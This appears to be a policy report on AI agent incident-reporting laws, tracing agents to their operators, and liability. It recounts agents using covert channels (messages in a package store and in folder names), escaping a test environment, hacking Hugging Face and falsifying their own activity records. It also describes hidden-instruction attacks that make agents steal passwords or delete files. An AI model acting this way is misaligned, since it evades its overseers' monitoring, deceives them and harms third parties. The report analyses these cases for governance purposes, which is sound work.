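| EU AI Act, Article 73: enacted, with little practical effect before December 2027 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | The system's provider, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
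| EU AI Act, Article 55: in force, enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk in the EU's sense | The model provider, to the European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; under the voluntary Code of Practice, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53: in force | Critical safety incident | Developers of the most powerful models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
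| New York's RAISE Act: enacted, applies from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | The same kind of developers, to DIGIT, a new state office | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger, as in California |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12: in force, with a transition period for older systems | Serious incident | Developers, providers, deployers and users, to the competent authority | The law leaves the details to the government |
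| China's Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents: in force since November 2025 | Cybersecurity incident that officials would class as "relatively major" or worse | Network operators, to the authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 2 for central state bodies; 4 for most others |

Some guides, including *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, describe Article 73's 15-, 10- and 2-day limits without mentioning that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Illinois has also enacted a 72-hour deadline in SB 315, which takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and uses essentially the same definition as California and New York.

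The American definition of a "critical safety incident" has four categories. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The second and third are theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is physically injured. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

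None of these would cover the payment agent. Suppose each of the 5,000 customers loses €20,000 before anyone stops the batch. The total loss would be €100 million, far below $1 billion, and nobody would be hurt. The agent's provider is probably outside the American laws anyway, and the EU's high-risk rules don't cover paying invoices. Vietnam's authorities might expect a report. Chinese rules could apply too, since they include software faults among the possible causes of a cybersecurity incident and set one threshold at 5 million yuan in direct losses.

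Agents also blur the line between harm caused by AI and attacks on AI systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, covers the first but excludes attacks by outsiders. That limit is reasonable for a study, but it would cause problems in a law that covers agents. If a hidden instruction in a web page makes an agent steal its user's passwords, the incident is both an attack on the agent and harm caused by the agent. The agent provider should not have to decide between the two before reporting it.

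### From the first notice to publication

Short deadlines are realistic only if the first report can be incomplete. Article 73 permits this, and China's Measures let operators send the basic facts first and the rest later. For the payment agent, a useful first notice would identify the product and version, the number of customers affected, what the agent did and whether it is still running. It should also list any passwords or keys that others need to replace, but it can leave the cause for a later report.

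An incident report under California's SB 53 needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description in plain words. Corrections and additions are optional. The EU's Code of Practice goes much further, asking signatories for the chain of events, the cause as far as they know it, their response, and related patterns, which can include data on near misses. Signatories send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

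Under most of these rules, incident reports go to a public authority rather than to the person or firm the agent has harmed. This is a serious omission, because a victim can change a stolen password immediately, while an authority may need a week to find out whose it was. A firm should therefore warn the victims before filing the report. Data protection law sometimes requires firms to warn the people affected, but only if the incident exposed personal data.

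After reporting under Article 73, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A provider can comply by repairing a separate copy. SB 53 gives the Californian office no comparable power to demand an investigation or a second report. According to PPC Land, the Commission's draft procedural regulation of March 2026 would let the Commission demand access to a model's weights and source code, and even the same level of access as the provider's own employees.

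Reporting rules differ most in what they make public. California publishes only a yearly summary that combines the reports. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that New York's reports will be exempt from the state's public records law. Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from companies that chose to describe them, from victims or from journalists.

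### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face shows that many warning signs can precede an incident. In May 2026, agents in separate training tasks began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

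On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but decided that it did not need to stop. The store crashed on 4 July, and the next day staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline, removed the shared password and restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents were writing messages to each other again, this time in the names of folders.

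The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to stolen Hugging Face passwords. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and found the connection, which OpenAI announced on 21 July.

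The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later reconstructed the agents' behaviour and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Perez. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the review and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The review therefore starts after most of the warning signs that, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on. For May and June, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account, which is fairly frank.

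It is doubtful that American law required any report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) consider the deception category the only possible basis for a reporting duty, since the attack caused no physical harm. They think one could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to provoke such deception. It is hardest to show that the attack demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. They wrote in July, before it emerged that some agents had falsified the records of their own activity. The falsification strengthens the argument for deception, but not for catastrophic risk.

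If SB 53 did apply, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. Under New York's RAISE Act, the deadline would have been 23 July, but that law did not yet apply. With either deadline, the news would have come out no sooner than it did through OpenAI's own announcement. An earlier warning would have required a duty to report the escape from the test environment in May or the loss of control over the software store in early July.

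EU law is somewhat clearer. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights duties, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and then reused it for models. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the EU's sense, and "property" seems to mean physical objects.

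The Commission's guidelines and the Code, which OpenAI has signed, add serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither binds a court, but the Institute for Law & AI finds the wider reading persuasive because the duty is meant to inform regulators of dangers they cannot see for themselves. Under the Code, a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days of the signatory learning that its model was involved, which would have made the deadline 25 July.

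The Act's coverage is also disputed. It applies mainly to models on the EU market, and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the intrusion, also took part. This makes the case for a report much stronger, and a report that left out the internal model would have been misleading.

OpenAI reported one attack to the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI did not report another attack, in May, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software registry. Some of the packages tried to steal passwords. If a company can report one attack and not the other without clearly breaking the law, the Commission needs to define the reporting threshold more precisely.

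### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to collect Australian health data entered three government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It obtained public information and non-public files containing general Medicare data. OpenAI detected this in August and told the government in September by emailing a general public inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

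No Australian law required a report. The American laws would probably not have covered the incident either, since nobody was hurt, and it is debatable whether reading general statistics is a "serious" cybersecurity breach in the EU's sense. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. If a report had been due within 72 hours of discovery, the Australian government would have learned of the incident by 3 September at the latest.

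OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Companies often want to understand an incident before they describe it. That is a good reason to delay a public statement, but a poor reason to delay telling the website's owner, who has its own logs and may be able to explain within an hour something that would take the company weeks to work out.

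On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government has announced that it will introduce such a reporting duty, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review itself does not create the duty or set a start date. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support a mandatory reporting duty, Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports.

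### Anthropic's and Google's tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had also run on 15 systems. At least three months passed between the first test and the disclosure. The reporting deadlines run from discovery, so whether the disclosure was late depends on when Anthropic discovered the breaches.

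Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

The law applies to both cases much as it does to Hugging Face. Without physical injury or enormous damage, the state laws would require a report only if the models had deceived their developers in the way the fourth category describes. Google and Anthropic have both signed the EU's Code, so if the Act covered the model involved, each should have told the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. Code that ran on 15 strangers' computers looks serious enough. A report to the AI Office did not have to be public, so Google's public silence does not show that it broke the Code.

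In the Gemini case, the laboratory may have known about the breach before Google did. The EU and American rules apply to the developer but not to the tester. New York will let members of the public report suspected incidents to DIGIT, so a laboratory could report one but would not have to. A developer can fill this gap with a contract that requires every tester to notify the developer and any victim within a day.

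After these cases, OpenAI pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). That is slower than New York's deadline and faster than California's, and the pledge could cover incidents that neither law does. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which incidents qualify. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reports that the company has also asked Congress for mandatory national rules that include incident reporting.

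### What a systemic risk report would contain

All of these rules start from a single incident or a single developer's model. A risk that spreads across many firms can stay below every reporting threshold, because each firm sees only its own small loss. A report on such a risk would have to describe what the affected agents have in common.

| What the agents share | What the report should state | Who could see it |
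|---|---|---|
| A model | Which model and version, how many agents depend on it, and what happens to them if it fails or changes | The model provider; partly the agent providers |
| An add-on | Its publisher, version and fingerprint, the number of installations and the access it has | The distribution platform; agent providers whose programs load it |
| A channel or credential | Which agents can pass each other tasks, files or passwords, and whether anyone intended this | Whoever runs the shared service; a deployer with several agents |
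| A pattern of failure | The kind of error, its timing, and how much more often it occurs than usual | A bank, online shop or other service that many agents use |

Suppose one in a thousand customers normally has a duplicate payment on a given day. Among 5,000 customers, the bank would expect about five. If 60 customers have one in a single morning, a common cause is far more likely than coincidence. Each of them sees only one or two strange payments and may blame its own bookkeeper. The bank can see the pattern but may not know that all 60 use the same agent or the same model. The model provider may know that they use its model but has no record of the payments.

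Someone has to combine what banks and providers know. A public authority could do it if banks reported unusual patterns and providers reported which products rely on which models. A shared industry body could do it too, and firms might trust it more with commercial secrets. In either case, the reports must name agents and models the same way, or nobody will be able to match them.

The Hugging Face incident shows why such a report should cover channels between agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but OpenAI had given many of them the same password to the software store. One agent found 14 Hugging Face passwords and posted them for the others. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. A report that treated each agent's conduct as a separate incident would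 have left out the main danger, which was the channel between them.

By 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a cybersecurity test were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. A report filed then would have come two weeks before the attack. It might not have prevented anything, because OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the messages even in early July. An outside reader might have missed it too. But if the reporting form had included a question about whether supposedly isolated agents could communicate, someone would have had to answer it.

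Few governments could use such reports yet. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They also found that countries were particularly weak at exchanging risk information with each other. That weakness matters for agents because the evidence about an incident may be split between a model provider in California, an agent provider in Berlin and a bank in Singapore.

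### Whether reporting is worth the trouble

A report is useful only if the office that receives it can understand it and act on it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit. California's emergency office has long experience with fires and earthquakes, but presumably less with AI agents that forge passwords. It may share reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but not with other developers exposed to the same fault.

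This is more a reason to choose better recipients for reports than to require fewer of them. Most of the work is in investigating an incident and writing it up, so sending the report to a second reader takes little extra effort. Arnold and Llerena want states to share reports with allies and with federal agencies that have the relevant expertise. The AI Act already allows the EU to exchange confidential information with countries that have a suitable agreement. The Institute for Law & AI also proposes letting California compel records and testimony, hire outside experts and send confidential alerts to other developers at risk. California published its own recommendations for AI safety legislation on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*), but they are not law.

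Too many incident reports could be as useless as too few. Security tools raise alerts constantly, and most are harmless. If firms had to report every alert, officials would have little time for the serious ones, and firms would spend time on paperwork instead of repairs.

Lawmakers can limit the volume of reports by choosing triggers that people can observe, such as an agent leaving its test environment or entering a third party's system. These events are easier to recognise than "materially increased catastrophic risk", which cautious lawyers may interpret much more broadly than bold ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a law can cover a wider range of events if most reports are short and only the worst events require detailed ones. Firms could combine lesser events in a periodic summary. For the payment agent, this might mean a one-page notice after the first confirmed pattern of duplicates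 and a monthly count of smaller errors.

The number of reports will be hard to interpret. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about a proposed federal law, describes today's misaligned models as "loud", meaning that they cheat openly. It raises the concern that reports could fall because later models hide their conduct better, even though the danger has grown. Regulators should therefore test directly whether firms detect incidents, for instance by checking whether a firm notices a staged breach.

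Firms also fear that a report will be used as evidence against them. A provider that expects a fine for every admission may tell its engineers not to record problems, or may decide too quickly that nothing reportable has happened. The EU's Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but an authority can still investigate the reported incident.

The United States introduced a partial solution for aviation in 1976. Pilots who make a dangerous mistake can send a confidential report to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. If a pilot reports within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually not fine her or suspend her licence for an unintentional violation, even if it learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must report accidents separately.

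The aviation system is an imperfect model for AI because it mainly protects individuals, whereas a company usually decides whether to report an AI incident. A full amnesty would be too generous to a company that ran a reckless test and reported it the next morning. There are also so few AI firms that removing the company's name from a report may not hide who wrote it. For example, readers would have guessed OpenAI from a report that mentioned 1,200 agents and a software store.

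A narrower protection would suit companies better. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an Australian parliamentary committee has proposed barring regulators from using the information in certain mandatory reports to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. China's Measures on cybersecurity incidents, which are in force, allow leniency towards operators that had taken reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time. Employees who report a danger their company would rather ignore need separate protection, and the aviation model suits them well.

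Finally, a report may teach attackers how to repeat the attack. A description of an unrepaired flaw in a payment agent, for example, would be very useful to a thief. Even a confidential report carries some danger because governments have leaks and break-ins, so a first notice should leave out working attack code.

Secrecy also prevents outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, many with no official role, asked the most useful questions about the Hugging Face attack, and could do so only because the companies had made it public. The usual practice for software flaws is to tell the maker first and publish the details later. OpenAI told the maker of Artifactory about one flaw on 6 July, a day after finding the compromise, and published the technical details in late August. An authority could likewise alert the firms that need to make repairs, give them a fixed period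 to do so, and then publish an account detailed enough for outsiders to check. Without a fixed period, a firm could keep delaying an embarrassing report by saying its repairs were unfinished.

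## Tracing an action to an agent and its operator

Before anyone can report an agent's mistake or stop it from happening again, they have to know which agent made it and who operates that agent. Suppose a stationer's website receives a €12,000 order for 400 boxes of paper from a firm's account at 3:12 on a Sunday morning. On Monday the firm's manager says nobody there asked for it. The firm's agent may have misread a quantity or followed a hidden instruction, a thief may have used the firm's password, or an employee may have placed the order and forgotten. The stationer needs to know which happened, because a stolen password and a faulty agent call for different responses.

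### Why the stationer cannot tell

People often give an agent their own username and password, so the website receives the same login and clicks as it would from the person. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, describes this habit as common and warns that firms serving consumers may struggle to tell an agent from a human.

Other clues are weak. The IP address, or network address, that the order came from may belong to a cloud host with thousands of customers. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, are unreliable. Superhuman clicking speed may show that a program is acting, but it doesn't identify the person the program works for.

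An agent that connects through an API usually presents a key or token, a string of characters that works much like a password. Anyone who obtains an ordinary key can use it, so it doesn't prove who sent the request. Even when its rightful holder uses it, the key identifies only an account at one service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a token can't be used to link an agent's activity at two shops, or to link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

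The EU AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, in force since August 2026, doesn't solve the problem of tracing an action to an agent and its operator. It covers systems that interact directly with people, not an agent filling in an order form, and it doesn't require an agent to disclose whom it is acting for.

### The chain of evidence

Five records could together connect the order to the firm. Each has a different weakness.

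| Record | Who creates it | Who can forge or lose it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | The agent provider or a registration service | Anyone can copy an ID that has no signature; the register may be out of date | Which agent the sender claims to be |
| Signed credential | An issuer, such as the agent provider, for a secret key that the agent's program holds | A thief who steals the key; a careless or dishonest issuer | That the sender had the key |
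| Record of delegated authority | The user or deployer, usually through a login service | Anyone who can act as the user, which may include the agent | What the agent was allowed to do, for whom and until when |
| Log of tool calls | The agent's program | Whoever controls the computer, and the agent if it can edit the log | What the agent requested, and in what order |
| Receiving service's log | The stationer or bank | The service itself, which may also delete it too soon | What arrived, when, and how the service responded |

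Suppose the firm had given its agent an ID of its own instead of the manager's password. The order would arrive with that ID, and the stationer could use it to look up the product and its provider. But the ID alone wouldn't prove which agent sent the order, because an attacker could have attached a genuine ID to a different agent.

The signed credential makes this much harder. The agent's program holds a secret key, and the agent provider has signed a statement that the matching public key belongs to this agent. The program signs the order with the secret key, and the stationer checks the signature with the public key. A thief who knows only the manager's password cannot produce that signature.

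Signatures made with DPoP, a protocol that NIST mentions as a defence against stolen tokens, cover a request's type and address but not its contents. Such a signature would show that the agent's program sent an order, but not how many boxes it ordered, so the program should also sign the order itself.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the program is the one the provider wrote. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) presents a prototype that ties an agent to its operator through a biometric check and produces a mathematical proof of which program ran. The proof would expose a substituted program but not an instruction hidden in a catalogue, because that instruction changes only the program's input.

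The record of delegated authority shows that the manager let the agent buy up to ten boxes per order from this stationer. The agent therefore exceeded its authority, and the stationer's system could have rejected the order if it had checked the record. But if the agent runs on the manager's computer under her account, it may be able to approve a higher limit itself. Raising the limit should require something the agent cannot supply, such as her fingerprint on a separate phone.

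The log of tool calls shows that the agent opened a catalogue page at 3:10 and that the model requested 400 boxes a minute later. If the log includes the page's text, the firm can look for a hidden instruction, but it still may not learn why the model chose 400. The agent must not be able to edit the log, since some of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their own activity. The firm might also be tempted to edit it. One remedy is to send a short fingerprint of each entry to an outside party as soon as it is written, which exposes later changes without revealing the contents.

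The stationer's log shows an order for 400 boxes with a valid signature. The stationer wants to be paid, so the firm may not trust this log either. But the stationer doesn't have the agent's secret key, so it could not have forged the order. Together, the records make it very likely that the firm's own agent placed the order and went beyond its limit. They don't settle who has to pay for the paper.

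Even a complete chain can mislead if someone has stolen the key. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, warn that too much trust in IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to refute them. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

### How long to keep the logs

The AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. This rule is enacted but, like the other high-risk duties, does not apply until December 2027. China's Cybersecurity Law already requires companies that run online services to keep their network logs for at least six months.

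Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for payments, because EU payment law gives consumers up to 13 months to dispute a payment they did not authorise. A customer could complain in the tenth month, after the agent provider had lawfully deleted the log in the seventh. But data protection law forbids firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

Firms can reduce this conflict by keeping some records longer than others. The signed order, the credential and the spending limit take up little space and reveal little beyond the purchase, so a firm can keep them until nobody can dispute the payment. The full text that the agent read may include private emails, so a firm should delete it much sooner unless someone has reported a problem.

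### The proposals by Chan and colleagues

The 2024 paper proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which roughly means one chat session or one running copy of an agent. Two copies of the same product may behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one. The ID would have one part for the system and another for the instance. It could link to the system's documentation, to past incidents, and to the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that the instance created.

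Chan and colleagues illustrate the idea with scam calls. A fraudster has an agent create several sub-agents, possibly through different companies, each of which phones victims. The telephone company records the sub-agent's ID with each call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the companies that run the sub-agents, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police might reach the same person by tracing IP addresses, so the main benefit of IDs here is speed.

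A fraudster would presumably choose a company that doesn't issue IDs. The telephone company could then refuse a line to any agent without one, and other services could limit how many requests such agents send. But the paper recommends only limited experiments, mainly for agents that move significant sums or contact people. It also recommends that agents without IDs keep their access to services.

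The 2025 paper separates an agent's ID from identity binding, its term for linking the agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Number plates work similarly, since other drivers can see the plate while the owner's name stays in a register. The paper also proposes that websites have separate entrances for agents. The stationer could offer agents a faster interface, require IDs there, and close it during an incident while people continue to shop.

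An ID could include certificates, for example one confirming that a person reviews the agent's actions, but certificates can give false assurance. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Certificates for "verified" agents could likewise attract the operators who most need to look respectable.

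### What governments and companies have built

NIST is still at the planning stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies how to link an agent to the person it acts for and how to protect its logs from tampering. Their draft covers agents inside an organisation, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the stationer's problem. A later phase could include agents that serve the public.

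The draft received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and is still collecting feedback (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The practice guide it plans to produce would be voluntary.

Existing protocols provide parts of the chain from an action to an agent and its operator. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password, and MCP relies on it to connect agents to tools. Its Rich Authorization Requests extension allows more precise permissions, such as paying a specific amount to one recipient. SPIFFE gives programs inside a company their own credentials. For consumers, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives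 to passwords, is working on agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies signed delegation to shopping. The user signs a "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy, and the shop and the payment firms can check it. A signed mandate for ten boxes would have been strong evidence that the user had not authorized the order for 400.

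Some developers want to avoid a central register. *AWiki* (Chang, 2026) describes agent identities based on decentralised identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. In a typical design, the operator publishes the agent's public key at a web address it controls, and any service can use the key to check the agent's signature. A valid signature proves that the agent belongs to that address, but the service still has to find out who controls the address.

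Many such proposals are never adopted. *Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, expired in 2026 without becoming a standard. *AI Identity*, a survey from April 2026, found no technical standard that covers a delegation from beginning to end.

China's May 2026 Implementation Opinions, which have no legal force, propose exploring a national registration platform that would assign digital IDs to agents, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. City News Service reports that authorities plan to build the platform, but the Opinions don't go that far, and they don't require any agent to have an ID. They also suggest exploring blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to make agents' behaviour traceable in important uses.

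According to MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), China's guidance standards on connecting agents describe a registration service that verifies an agent, opens an account for it, gives it a unique code and issues its credentials, which the service can later suspend or revoke. Two agents have to authenticate each other before they interact. By contrast, the register in a US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would list agent providers, not each running agent.

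### Where the trail breaks

If the firm's agent hands the order to three sub-agents that all use its credential, the stationer cannot tell them apart. Each sub-agent needs its own credential, a link to the agent that created it, and no more authority than that agent had. OAuth can already record who is acting for whom over several steps. But if a user copies text from one agent into another by hand, no provider knows that the two are connected. A provider could look for such connections by searching its customers' inputs for similarities, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high.

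Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights) and run an agent on a private computer, in which case no provider holds an account or a log. The 2024 paper suggests a free, automatic ID service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. This would keep honest hobbyists from being locked out, but a fraudster could collect a thousand IDs in an afternoon. For purchases, the stationer would be better off relying on something harder to get in bulk, such as a deposit or a bank account in a verified name.

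If five employees and two agents share the firm's purchasing account, the stationer's log links each order only to that account. This is the easiest case to fix. The firm can give every person and agent a separate login, and the stationer can let a business customer create several logins under one account.

**Operators abroad.** An ID may lead to an agent provider in one country and an operator in another, where nobody enforces the stationer's court order. Within the EU, the e-evidence regulation has made tracing operators across borders somewhat easier. Since August 2026, it has let authorities in one member state order certain online services in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. But it covers only criminal cases, and a disputed purchase usually isn't one. The stationer can protect itself by asking unknown foreign agents to pay in advance, which burdens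 honest customers less than a ban would.

Operators can also lend or sell their IDs. An action can then be traced only to the original holder, but that gives the holder a reason to be careful about who gets an ID next.

### Privacy and sealed identities

Records detailed enough to trace a fraud also show what honest people read and buy. If an agent used one permanent ID at a pharmacy, a trade union and a newspaper, anyone who combined their logs could build a profile of its user. Chan and colleagues fear that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an agent, and that services could use such data to rank people and unfairly exclude some. Attackers could use leaked records to identify valuable targets and plant instructions on the websites those targets' agents visit most. Less anonymity could also deter whistleblowers.

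South Korea's experience with a real-name rule supports these concerns. From 2007, large websites there had to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that it restricted free speech and had not clearly reduced illegal posts.

A better design keeps the operator's identity confidential by default. The operator proves its identity to a trusted intermediary, which issues a credential confirming only that the intermediary knows who the operator is. A business dealing with the agent sees the credential but not the operator's name. If a serious dispute arises, a court can order the intermediary to reveal the name. Chan and colleagues compare this to internet providers, which can identify a subscriber in a criminal investigation.

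The intermediary can also give the agent a different ID for each service, so that the pharmacy and the newspaper cannot combine their records. Two shops would then find it harder to notice that the same agent had cheated both, but they could send the IDs they saw to the intermediary, which could match them without naming anyone.

Most victims don't need to know the operator's name. Few people would go to court over a €50 order, but the intermediary could forward their complaint to the operator and suspend the credential if the operator didn't respond. This would stop many small abuses without revealing anyone's identity.

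The intermediary is the weak point, because hackers will want its database and requiring a "lawful request" offers little protection where courts do whatever the government wants. Splitting the information between two organisations in different countries helps, because neither can then identify an operator alone. Telling operators afterwards when someone has unsealed their identity also helps. Both measures slow investigations, and a determined government may still obtain an operator's identity.

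It makes sense to require traceable IDs only where an agent can do considerable harm, such as when it makes large payments or phones strangers. A firm whose agent buys paper from a stationer loses almost no privacy if the agent has an ID, because the stationer already knows the firm's name and address from delivering there. A person whose agent reads about the symptoms of an illness would lose much more privacy, and the ID would prevent hardly any harm.

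## Who is responsible for what an agent does

Good records can show which agent acted and who operated it, but they don't settle who has to pay for the damage. Few laws deal specifically with liability for AI agents, so courts mostly have to apply general rules on contracts, negligence and defective products.

Suppose a photography studio uses an agent from an online marketplace to sort its archive and look up the places in its pictures. A web page the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to delete the archive, and the agent permanently deletes 3,000 pictures the studio took for a hotel. The studio has no backup. Repeating the work will cost the hotel €30,000, and nobody can find the person who wrote the instruction.

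### Cause, duty and payment

"Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the loss, who broke a duty, or who should pay the hotel, and these questions can have different answers.

| Party | Contribution to the loss | Duty it may have broken |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the web page | Wrote the hidden instruction | Criminal law against damaging data |
| Model provider | Its model treated the instruction as part of the job | Reasonable care in training the model and warning customers |
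| Agent provider | Let the agent delete files permanently without approval | Reasonable care in design; product safety |
| Marketplace | Kept the listing after an earlier complaint about deleted files | Possibly reasonable care |
| Studio | Gave the agent the whole archive and kept no backup | Its contract with the hotel |

Courts usually test cause by asking whether the loss would have happened without a party's conduct. That test rules out none of the five parties here, because the pictures might well have survived if any one of them had acted differently. Asking about duties narrows the list, but only after an argument about what each firm should have done. Who pays is a separate choice. The law sometimes makes a blameless party pay because it profits from the risk or can insure against it cheaply, and the author of the page, who behaved worst, will pay nothing.

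Agents make all three questions harder. They have many contributors, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe as a "many hands" problem that duties to share information do not adequately solve. They also act in unexpected ways. When Anthropic's vending machine agent moved to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Negligence law generally covers only harm that a careful firm could foresee, and courts usually ask about the kind of harm rather than its details. Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would order live fish, but a careful firm could have foreseen that journalists would talk it into bad deals.

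Intention is harder, because fraud, many crimes and some rules of contract depend on what somebody knew or wanted. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. It looked at what the programmer knew. This works for a program with fixed rules, but less well for a model whose makers can't predict its answers. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions and propose judging their behaviour by objective standards. The deletion is an easy case under such standards, since no careful human assistant would erase an archive because of instructions on a website.

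### The deployer as employer

An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Applying this rule to agents would make the studio pay the hotel. The studio chose the agent, benefited from its work and decided which files it could reach. The hotel also has a contract with the studio, so it wouldn't need to find out who trained the model.

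Employers can train, supervise and dismiss their staff. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies the law and economics of human representatives to AI agents and finds familiar problems. An agent has discretion, may know things that the person it acts for does not, and may not act loyally. The usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

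*Agents of Chaos*, a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, gives practical reasons to doubt the comparison with employees. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), twenty researchers tested live agents for two weeks. One of these agents, described earlier, deleted its files for a stranger who used its owner's display name, a mistake most employees would not make because they would recognise their boss.

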